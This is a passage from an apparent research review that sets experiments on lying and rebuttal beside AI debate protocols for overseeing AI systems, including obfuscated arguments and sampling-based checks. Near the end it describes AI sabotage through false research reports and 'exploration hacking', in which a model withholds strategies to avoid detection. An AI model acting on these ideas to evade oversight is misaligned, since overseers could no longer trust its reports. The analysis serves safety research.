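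A clear legal rule about the burden of proof might help the parties avoid the wasteful equilibrium. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) examines civil cases in which the parties can distort evidence about how careful somebody was. The preponderance standard, combined with common-law rules that exclude some evidence, can give people the right incentives to take care, but inefficient equilibria are also possible. Telling courts which party has the burden can then help everybody coordinate on a better equilibrium. Vaccari's lawyers have a similar problem because each needs to know what the judge will do when their reports conflict, which they could predict if the law stated the burden in advance.

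## Do people tell the truth when an opponent can answer?

In laboratory experiments, people still often exaggerate or lie when an opponent can answer them, although hearing both sides sometimes helps their listeners. In Vaccari's truthful equilibrium, the first speaker stays honest because the opponent could make a costly reply. Most of the experiments test only part of that mechanism, and in many of them lying costs nothing.

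### Exaggeration when lying is free

Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, ran an experiment in which senders spoke one after the other and could say anything without penalty. They varied the number of senders, the size of the senders' biases, and whether those biases were in the same direction. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, a second sender helps if the two are biased in opposite directions. In the experiment, decision makers did no better with two senders than with one, whether the senders' biases were opposed or aligned.

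The decision makers extracted the same amount of information in every condition, and more than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon think the senders followed a simple habit of "naïve exaggeration," which the decision makers recognised and corrected for. This would explain why the second opinion helped so little. A decision maker who knows that an adviser usually adds 10 to the truth can subtract 10, and then learns little from a second adviser with the same information.

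Correcting for exaggeration may be harder when the receiver doesn't know what the senders want. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders with private biases reported simultaneously. They exaggerated more and more over time, and communication unravelled. In another of their experiments, players were exaggerating persistently by the last round, which Minozzi and Woon took as a sign that competition crowds out people's aversion to lying. These experiments differ in more than the order of speaking, so we can't isolate the effect of taking turns by comparing them.

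In Vaccari's courtroom model, a prosecutor who exaggerates a sound case can lose it under the light burden but not under the strict one. The strict burden is therefore safer if real prosecutors exaggerate like the senders in these experiments. But the 2019 experiment did not penalize exaggeration, and people might exaggerate less if they faced a penalty.

Experiments with more than one question have had somewhat better results. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2014) tested Battaglini's idea of relying on each sender for a different part of the answer. People behaved as the theory predicts when each sender's ideal decision partly matched the receiver's, but did so less reliably when the researchers removed this overlap in some states. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016)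 also reported full revelation in particular settings, but receivers usually got only part of the information, and senders again exaggerated.

### Fines for lying, and reasons that listeners can check

In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) did penalize lying. They recruited 324 students at a large American public university to answer multiple-choice maths problems from the SAT, a college admissions test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Students earned 50 cents for each correct answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one.

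For each problem, the researchers picked two participants at random to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other expert's payoffs were the reverse. The listeners knew that the experts were opposed, but not which one was on their side. In the basic version, each expert recommended an answer and could not respond to the other.

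Some versions added a fine for lying. In others, the experimenter checked the experts' statements and replaced any false ones before the listeners received them. In still others, the experts took turns giving reasons for their answers, with three chances each. The table shows the estimated changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Version | Change in how often experts told the truth, compared with the basic version | Change in how often listeners were right, compared with having no experts |
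|---|---|---|
| Basic version | – | +14* |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $5 fine for lying | +45 | +50 |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 |
| Every statement checked, no fine | +22* | +54 |
| Every statement checked, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Experts exchange reasons for free | −11* | +44 |
| Experts pay $1 each time they give a reason | −5* | +43 |

Surprisingly, Boudreau and McCubbins found no significant difference between the $1 and $15 fines in how much they increased truth-telling. An expert who wanted wrong answers gained $1 for each listener who switched from the right answer to the wrong one, so a lie could earn up to $11 with the usual 11 listeners. A $15 fine therefore makes lying unprofitable whatever the listeners do, but a $1 fine should deter only an expert who expects to mislead no more than one of them. The estimates are imprecise, so the larger fine may still have had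 a somewhat bigger effect.

This is encouraging for Vaccari's model, in which any cost of lying above zero deters the first speaker. But the model's result depends on the second speaker being able to defeat the lie, and the experts who faced fines couldn't answer each other. They also had only two possible statements, so an honest expert couldn't make a stronger claim that would have been too expensive for a dishonest one.

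When the experts took turns, the one who wanted wrong answers lied every time, even though the other could reply. The other always told the truth, so listeners always heard conflicting advice. They still did much better than people who had no advice, and better than listeners in the basic version. This is probably because the exchange gave them reasons they could check, and a good reason helps people solve a maths problem for themselves. The researchers introduced reasons and turn-taking together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

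In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used the same experimental design to test whether weaker listeners benefit too. They measured mathematical skill by SAT scores, which ranged from 450 to a perfect 800. Weaker listeners still did worse than stronger ones after hearing two opposed experts, but fines, checking and the exchange of reasons all closed that gap. Even after an exchange of reasons, people did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as we would expect if reasons help mainly when listeners can follow them.

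### What listeners conclude from agreement

Receivers in Vaccari's truthful equilibrium believe two reports when they match. Many listeners in the 2008 experiment seem to have done this even in the basic version, which had no fine for lying. When both experts gave the correct answer, listeners were 37 percentage points more likely to get it right. Under standard theory, they should have ignored the experts, since neither statement was reliable by itself. But Boudreau and McCubbins report that the experts in this version agreed on a false answer only twice, so trusting them when they agreed was a good rule.

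The listeners didn't apply the rule consistently. With a fine of $1 or $5, the experts never agreed on a false answer, yet hearing two true statements gave listeners no significant advantage. The researchers suggest that the fine may have changed what listeners assumed about the experts. A court that announces penalties for lying might therefore change both what witnesses say and how jurors interpret it.

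Vaccari's result depends more on what the judge believes after the senders disagree, when the judge compares the second report with the burden of proof. Listeners choosing between "a" and "b" can't make that comparison, because neither statement is more extreme than the other.

Even when a rule is simple, some people in a laboratory won't follow it. Boudreau and McCubbins mention an earlier experiment in which people earned money for predicting that a coin had landed heads, whether or not it had, and only 86% predicted heads. Participants who behaved oddly in the 2008 experiment told the researchers that they had been bored, had made a mistake or had wanted to see what would happen. A first speaker facing such people might reasonably expect a lie to succeed sometimes.

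### When the chance to reply keeps people quiet

*Rules of Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa, 2008) compared speaking simultaneously with speaking in turn, and found that replies can make a debate less informative. The 165 participants, almost all undergraduates, played 20 rounds in groups of two speakers and one listener. The listener had a hidden number, either 0 or 10 with equal probability, and chose a whole number from 0 to 10. One speaker wanted the choice to be 0, and the other wanted 10. Each person earned 100 tokens minus the squared distance between the choice and their own number. Participants were paid for three randomly chosen rounds, at $7 per 100 tokens.

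A speaker could only send their own number or stay silent, so nobody could lie. If the number matched the listener's, the listener learned that it did. In one version of the game, the listener learned nothing from a number that didn't match.

In that version, speakers who choose simultaneously should always speak. If both are silent, the listener should choose 5, which gives everyone 75 tokens. If only the opponent is silent, speaking gives an even chance of 100 tokens or 75, for an average of 87.5. If the opponent speaks, speaking too gives an average of 50, while staying silent gives 37.5.

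The incentives change when speakers can keep replying until neither has anything to add. If one speaker's message fails to persuade, the other can reply with the message that will. A speaker who breaks the silence therefore gets an average of 50 tokens, fewer than the 75 from mutual silence.

The participants' behaviour moved towards this prediction. Speakers sent their message 67% of the time when they chose simultaneously, but when they took turns, the first speaker did so only 35% of the time. That rate fell from 51% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. In the last five rounds, listeners learned their number 66% of the time when speakers chose simultaneously and 43% of the time when they took turns.

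The speakers understood when a reply was useful. The second speaker replied 90% of the time when the first speaker's message had failed to persuade the listener, but only 12% of the time when it had succeeded.

The order of speaking can matter a lot, but here the threat of a reply discouraged people from giving true information. Both speakers preferred a guaranteed compromise to a gamble, and they lost nothing by staying silent. By contrast, a lawyer in Vaccari's courtroom has no compromise to protect, and the result there assumes that speakers lose something by staying silent.

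In another version, the listener knew who had sent each message and could learn as much from a failed argument as from a successful one. The rules made no difference there, and people spoke about a third of the time under both. Concerns about fairness also kept some people quiet, including one who said they chose a "false sense of moral superiority over 25 extra tokens."

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

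The experiment closest to AI debate used long arguments instead of single numbers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to debate difficult questions about science fiction stories in front of a judge who hadn't read them. The 19 participants, who worked as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. They received hourly pay regardless of results, but the researchers ranked them on leaderboards and asked them to maximise their scores.

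Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, and a debater argued for each. The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. They could lie in their own words, but the system marked quotations from the story as genuine, so the judge could trust those. Each turn allowed up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

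The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she continued the debate. A judge who ended the debate immediately at 50–50 would score −1, while one who assigned 80% to the correct answer would score about −0.32 before the deduction. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer.

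For comparison, judges also held "consultancies" with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges would have scored better by staying at 50–50 than by consulting a single adviser. In a smaller comparison with the language model GPT-4 as the debater or adviser, debate had no advantage.

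The comparison between human debates and consultancies was not a clean randomised trial. The researchers added consultancies only in June, four months after data collection began, and the mix of participants changed over time. They ran partial checks for these differences.

The researchers assigned the answers, so one debater in every pair had to defend a false one. The experiment therefore shows whether judges can find the truth, but not whether facing an opponent would make someone choose to tell it. In the consultancies, where there was no opponent, dishonest advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time.

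### Why the judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues classified the errors in every debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, allowing more than one error per case. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debates, the opponent could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the failed debates the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In 21%, the debaters didn't engage with each other's arguments, and in 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side.

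The timing of replies also seems to have mattered. In a quarter of the failed debates, the judge stopped after the simultaneous opening statements, before either debater had answered the other. In another 8%, she changed her mind and stopped before either debater could respond to her new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round, but these figures cover only wrong verdicts, so they don't show how much it would have helped.

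Earlier debates about questions from the same collection were limited to one or two turns and had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues think the open-ended format may have made their own debates more useful, since a debater could never be sure of having the last word. But their judges could also question the debaters and couldn't see the story, which the earlier judges had 90 seconds to skim. The difference in results may therefore have had little to do with debaters' replies to each other.

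Judges usually decided strongly against any debater they caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to penalise lying heavily. Debaters who lied therefore risked losing, but the risk depended on the opponent noticing the lie and the judge agreeing. The penalty occasionally hurt the honest debater, who said something false and was exposed in 8% of the failed debates. At least one honest debater lied deliberately because it seemed like a good strategy.

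An opponent's failure to object may also have made claims more believable. Debaters quoted slightly less of the story per round than single advisers did, and the researchers suggest that a claim needs less evidence if an informed opponent has left it unchallenged. This is close to Lipman and Seppi's rule of believing a claim unless somebody refutes it. The rule is risky when the opponent is unskilled or the flaw in an argument is hard to locate. Michael and colleagues describe earlier human debates about physics in which dishonest debaters made long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, but nobody could confidently identify the faulty step. They did not find this a significant problem in their own debates, where the answers depended on passages that a debater could quote.

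### The comparison with courts

The consultancy errors support the usual argument for adversarial trials, that important evidence goes missing if nobody has a reason to present one side. Michael and colleagues also list the standard criticisms. The better lawyer may win, prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence, and each side can surprise the other with evidence it kept secret. Trials can be so slow and expensive that defendants accept plea bargains against their own interests.

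The researchers think that some of these problems would be easier to solve with AI. The same model could argue both sides, which would reduce differences in skill, and long debates would be cheaper to run. They also point out that the inquisitorial alternative needs a neutral investigator who already tries to find the truth, and training an AI system to do that is the original problem. They leave open whether weighing two opposing accounts reliably leads to the truth.

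Block, Parker and colleagues (2010) also compared the two legal systems in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) tested Shin's prediction that the two systems would respond differently when the decisive facts never came out. That test concerns missing evidence, not whether a reply deters a costly lie.

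### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests Vaccari's sequential model directly. *Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022) comes closest on the cost of lying, since it attaches a cost to misreporting by two senders who have the same information and conflicting interests. But both report privately to the decision maker, so neither can answer the other.

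| Experiment | Did opposed senders take turns? | Could they lie? | What did a lie cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minozzi and Woon, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Boudreau and McCubbins, versions with fines | No | Yes | $1, $5 or $15 |
| Boudreau and McCubbins, versions with reasons | Yes | Yes | No fine, but listeners could check the reasons |
| Dickson and colleagues | In half the versions | No, but they could stay silent | – |
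| Michael and colleagues | Yes, after simultaneous openings | Yes, except in quotations | No fine, but exposure could lose the debate |
| Albertazzi and colleagues | No | Yes | A misreporting cost |

In a direct test, researchers would show the first sender's report to the second and charge both according to the size of their lies. The scale would need to be long enough for the second sender to make a report that would be too expensive if it were false. Running the same game with simultaneous reports would isolate the effect of the order. Researchers could see how often second senders pay to answer a false report, and whether receivers reward them for it. To test whether the truthful equilibrium needs an announced rule, they could tell half the receivers which burden to apply and leave the rest to work it out.

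## Does AI debate meet the conditions for truthful reporting?

AI debate shares most of the features of Vaccari's model, but it doesn't penalise every lie. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater's only goal is to win, so the only risk in lying is that the opponent will lead the judge to a flaw the judge can check. That risk keeps debaters honest only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge recognises it.

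The other conditions are easier to arrange. The debaters take turns and see each other's statements, and the trainer makes their interests opposed by rewarding the winner. The judge can follow a rule that the trainer fixes in advance, so the result needn't depend on off-path beliefs. Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. If training rewards only winning, a debater has reason to prefer a false answer only when that answer is more likely to win.

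### Finding the lie in a long argument

Irving and colleagues claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but they treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debater can refute a claim even when the judge couldn't check all of it.

Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice must say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, chooses which half to contest. They repeat this until only one number is left.

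| Range that Bob contests | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 only | 1 | 0 |

Alice can't avoid this by splitting the count differently, because the correct counts for the two halves add up to six. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against her. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had no false count to contest. The method also works for a range of a trillion numbers, which takes about 40 splits, and the judge still tests only one number.

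Irving and colleagues generalise the example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They assume a judge whose working time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If somebody proposes a solution for the judge to check, as with a completed sudoku, the class grows to NP. With a debate of polynomial length, it grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. The proof works because these problems have the structure of a debate. The answer is yes if Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts.

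The theorem assumes optimal play, which is demanding because Bob must know at every split which half contains the false count. If the range extended to 300-digit numbers, no known method could count the primes in either half, so Bob would have to guess. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further and argues that research on overseeing powerful systems should centre on what they can learn.

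### When true statements mislead the judge

A debate can end in the wrong answer even if nobody lies. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two systems argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, so it was still wrong about 11% of the time. Kovařík and Carey (2019) modeled this kind of debate mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

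In Kovařík and Carey's model, the world is a list of features, and the debaters know all of them. Each debater names an answer and then reveals one feature per turn. The model leaves out lies about the features, since a lie would not help a debater if the opponent could point it out and the judge could test and penalise it. The judge updates on each feature by Bayes's rule but ignores that a debater chose to reveal it. Debaters do better the closer the judge's final belief is to their answer and the further it is from their opponent's.

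The judge reaches the correct conclusion if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when all three of its bolts are sound, and each debater has three turns. If the bolts are sound, the honest debater can show all three, and the judge will conclude that the bridge is safe whatever the opponent does.

Now suppose the bridge has ten bolts, all sound, and each debater has only two turns. Before the debate, the judge thinks each bolt is independently equally likely to be sound or faulty. The honest debater shows two sound bolts, and the opponent talks about the paint. Eight bolts remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 1 in 256. The debate has misled the judge because the honest debater had to show that all ten bolts were sound, while the opponent only had to avoid mentioning them.

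A less naive judge would get this case right. If any bolt were faulty, the opponent would have revealed it, so the fact that the opponent talked about paint instead is good evidence that the bridge is safe. Lipman and Seppi's rule of believing a claim unless somebody refutes it rests on this reasoning.

The rule is less useful when no single fact can refute the claim. Suppose a light is on if an odd number of its ten switches are up. A judge who knows the position of nine switches still can't be sure whether the light is on. If switches are usually down, the judge will feel confident after each statement but change sides whenever a debater reveals another switch that is up, so whoever speaks last may win. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by reversing the order of the debaters. If their payoffs change a lot, the outcome probably doesn't reflect the truth.

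The prime-counting method would solve the switch problem. Alice would say how many switches are up in each half of the row, Bob would contest the half she had miscounted, and after at most four splits the judge would look at one switch. Kovařík and Carey think it is critical to debate's success that debaters can make such broad claims and be held to them. Their model excludes these claims, so the failures it shows are less serious for debates that allow them.

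Broad claims don't prevent stalling, where the dishonest debater raises an objection that looks fatal but has an obscure answer. The honest debater has to spend a turn answering it, or several turns if the answer has several parts. With enough objections, the dishonest debater can use up the judge's patience.

A time limit can also mislead the judge when the arguments are independent pros and cons. In this version of the model, each argument adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, a measure of belief in which 0 means 50–50. Suppose there are ten arguments for a claim, each worth 1, and two against, each worth 3. They add up to +4, a probability of about 98%. But if each debater has only two turns, the judge hears arguments worth +2 and −6, and ends at about 2%. The judge doesn't favour the claim until each debater has had seven turns.

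### If the judge can't check anything

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model at least sees true facts. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat competitive debate as cheap talk, where the judge has only the debaters' words and some initial information. They conclude that competition alone can't guarantee any improvement over deciding without a debate.

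The proof has two parts. First, the judge can always ignore the debate, so the best judging rule leads to no more mistakes than having no debate. Second, whatever rule the judge uses, the debaters have an equilibrium in which they say the same things whether the answer is yes or no. The judge learns nothing in that equilibrium and makes at least as many mistakes as without a debate. In the worst case, the best error rate with a debate therefore equals the error rate without one.

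Chen and colleagues assert the second part in their appendix without fully deriving it, but an example with a hidden coin shows why it holds. Alice wins if the judge says heads, and Bob wins if the judge says tails. Their payoffs depend on what they say, not on how the coin landed. Any strategies that form an equilibrium when the coin lands heads therefore also form one when it lands tails, so the debaters can behave identically in both cases.

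If both debaters know how the coin landed, the judge does no better than guessing in any equilibrium. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff, and the coin doesn't change the game, so the chance that the judge says heads is the same whichever way it landed. Chen and colleagues claim only that the judge does no better than guessing in the worst case, and they suggest that competitive debate has helped in some experiments because the debaters reached a more informative equilibrium. The argument above is a reason to think instead that the judges could check something or the debaters weren't playing optimally.

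Irving and colleagues had already accepted that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals it. They argue that a debate should end in something the judge can see for herself. If Alice can ask the judge to look at the coin, her payoff depends on how it landed, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't apply when the judge tests for herself whether 15 is prime.

The objection therefore applies to any part of a debate that the judge has to take on trust, but it doesn't rule out debate in general. For example, a judge may be able to confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that it fairly represents the document.

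Chen and colleagues propose rewarding debaters for giving the judge new information about the right answer instead of for winning. In theory this is better, but to reward such information, a trainer needs some way of knowing the right answer. Their working version only instructs the models to cooperate, though it also checks their quotations against the source, so part of the conversation is more than cheap talk.

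### Misleading arguments and unaffordable replies

Even if a debate ends in a check, the honest side can lose if the judge misjudges the argument that leads there. In an equilibrium, each debater already knows the best available strategy, including any misleading argument the judge would accept. An honest equilibrium therefore requires that the honest debater can answer every misleading counterargument that would otherwise convince the judge. This condition is hard to meet with human judges, since some possible text may be a persuasive reply to almost anything.

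In practice, debate might produce truthful reports if misleading arguments are hard to find. A debater who has learned to argue honestly will probably lie badly at first and lose, so training may never teach it to lie well. But this is a claim about how training proceeds rather than about equilibrium, and it would be difficult to confirm. It also becomes less reassuring as systems get better at searching for arguments.

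A flaw can also be impossible to find in practice, even if the judge would recognise it. The human debates about physics that Michael and colleagues describe ran into this problem. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators didn't know. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) credits Barnes with identifying the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to settle.

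Prime numbers provide another example of this. A computer can quickly show that a 300-digit number is not prime, even when finding its factors is far beyond any existing computer. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She says that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses which half contains a factor each time the range is split, he needs about 500 correct guesses in a row.

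Computation in AI debate plays the role of cost in Vaccari's model. An obfuscated argument increases the computation Bob needs without adding much to what Alice needs. Bob then has a winning reply but not enough computation to produce it, so the threat of a reply no longer deters Alice from lying.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by not letting Alice choose how to divide up the question. The debaters agree on a procedure for answering it, Alice writes out every step, and Bob can object to any step he thinks is wrong. If the procedure is the quick test for primes, Bob only has to repeat the test and compare. The debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even when computing time is limited.

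Some steps may be human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. Holland and colleagues explain how the protocol handles them. Alice estimates the probability that the answer to such a step is yes. The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it with Alice's estimate to choose the answer. If Bob thinks her estimate is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge samples that step repeatedly to see who is right.

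The number of samples depends on K, which measures how much the final answer can change when the probabilities at individual steps change slightly. It doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the judge's work stays the same however long the argument is. But even if K is 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1 in 600, and the formula requires at least 19 million samples. If the disputed step is a human judgement, each sample is another human answer. Formulas in proofs often require far more samples than a practical system would need, but the figure shows that small disagreements can take a very large number of samples to settle.

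The larger drawback is that Alice has to produce the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who must document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone reviews it. The prime-counting debate was attractive because Alice only had to defend the part that Bob contested.

### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce prover-estimator debate, in which Alice can again divide the question into claims as she likes. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

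With this change, Alice can no longer win with the obfuscated argument about the 300-digit number. Bob can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't show that either estimate is too low, because she doesn't know which half is free of factors either. If neither debater can find the flaw in her argument, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computation than Alice uses, can always find estimates that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth.

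The method's weakness is that Bob can also use doubt against a true argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 true claims, and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice will find it hard to show that the chance should be 100%. But if no two errors can occur together, the 1% doubts add up to certainty that one of the claims is false, and her conclusion fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a correct argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

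Alice loses if she can find only unstable arguments for a true answer. Bob can still defeat false arguments, on average, whether or not they are stable. The protocol is therefore more likely to reject a true answer than to accept a false one. Rejecting a true answer is the safer mistake, but a protocol that rejected most true answers wouldn't be very useful.

### Catching a lie by sampling

Li and colleagues still require stability but simplify Bob's task. In their example, an AI system defends an assumption in a social science paper. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption.

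If there is really no majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie.

Now suppose Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false claim would be enough to create the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, so he doesn't have to check any of them.

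A number called ρ, which comes from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs, measures this sensitivity. In this example, ρ is the number of papers that Alice says support the assumption, divided by the smallest number of false claims that could have created the majority. The table assumes the judge sets a limit of 4.

| Papers that Alice says support the assumption | Fewest false claims if there is no majority | Bob's chance of catching a lie | ρ | Within the limit of 4? |
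|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | Yes |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | Yes |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 | No |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | No |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 | No |

The limit also rules out some honest arguments. If exactly 55 papers support the assumption, Alice's claim is true but she can't use this argument for it. Li and colleagues think such a restriction is natural when the evidence rests on imprecise human judgements, because an argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of such evidence is suspect.

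If a single paper is still too difficult for the judge to assess, Alice divides the claim about it into smaller claims and Bob samples again. They repeat this until, after d levels in total, a person can judge the last claim directly. Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, so his chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, this minimum is 1 in 64.

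A false answer might therefore survive a single run 63 times out of 64. An honest Alice always wins, so she still does slightly better than a dishonest one, but even a small advantage from lying could outweigh the difference. Repeating the debate fixes this, because after 293 runs the chance of catching a false answer is at least 99%. Checking everything would instead require 99³ judgements, or about 970,000.

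The saving is largest when the evidence overlaps, so that several claims support the same conclusion. It disappears for a chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary. If Alice presents 64 such steps at once, ρ is 64. If she instead halves the chain six times, ρ is 2 at each level, but multiplying across the six levels still gives 2⁶ = 64. Checking a long mathematical proof this way may therefore take as much work as reading every step.

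Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol that can only question the human judge and see the answers can do much better. If sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, the number of judgements needed grows in proportion to ρ^d. In the example with three levels, any such method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 human judgements, even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole structure of Alice's argument. With fewer questions, the judge would too often miss the few false claims that matter.

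A protocol would have to use more than the judge's answers to get past this limit. Mathematicians have stronger methods for checking computations when they can inspect the code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement this way.

### What the guarantees mean for training

These theorems show that honest strategies exist and do well, but a trainer also needs the systems to learn them. How much the training has to achieve depends on the kind of guarantee.

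| Guarantee | When honesty is the best policy | What has to happen in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium (Vaccari) | When the other sender and the judge also follow the equilibrium | Everybody must expect the truthful equilibrium and not another one |
| Stackelberg equilibrium (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | When Bob can adapt to whatever strategy Alice has chosen | Bob must learn a new reply whenever Alice finds a new way to mislead |
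| Dominant strategy (Li and colleagues) | Whatever the opponent does | Each debater must learn one honest strategy |

Vaccari's senders might settle on the wasteful equilibrium in which the defence has to exaggerate. Zero-sum debates don't have this problem in the same form, because every equilibrium gives a debater the same expected payoff. An honest debater who can guarantee a win in one equilibrium therefore can't lose in another. Vaccari's game isn't zero-sum, because lying uses up resources that neither lawyer gets.

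In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need this order because they construct Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed. During training, however, Alice's strategy keeps changing, so a response that defeated an earlier version may not work against the current one.

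Because Bob has a dominant strategy, he can sample Alice's claims in the same way whatever she does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and manageable. Sampling isn't strictly the best reply to everything Alice might do, since in a single run a Bob who knew which claim was false would do better to choose it. After enough runs, the difference almost disappears.

Li and colleagues also give a guarantee for each question separately, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that honest answers win on average over a set of questions. If 1% of the answers to 10,000 questions were false, that would still be 100 false answers, possibly on the questions that mattered most.

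Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, examine what a developer would have to show before relying on such a guarantee. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They had an early form of prover-estimator debate in mind. The developer would have to defend four claims:

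- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
- Near such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training while the system is in use keeps the error rate low.
- Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorems support only the second claim. The first could fail if a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. One test they suggest is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence she wasn't avoiding better strategies. They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they don't think anyone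 can currently make a strong safety case along these lines.

The setting is limited because of the fourth claim. The system would work in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, send back a report, and then be reset. A few false answers would do limited damage there, so a guarantee that holds only on average might be enough.

The argument also depends on the people who judge the final claims. Buhl and colleagues assume that these people reward the truth reliably enough, and they exclude questions about values, partly because they expect human judgements to be less systematically biased on technical questions. Li and colleagues' model rules out human error by defining the correct answer as the one that follows from the human judgements. Suppose the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong, and Alice loses if she fails in any of the 293 runs. If she always reports the facts,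 she has about a 95% chance of losing. She would be more likely to win if she learned which mistakes the judge makes and matched her reports to them.

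## What do experiments with language models show about answering an opponent?

In several experiments with language models, an opponent's reply has helped the judge, mostly when the judge was able and willing to check it. It has not made the replying model honest. A model trained to win by criticising another's claims learns to attack correct claims as well as false ones.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

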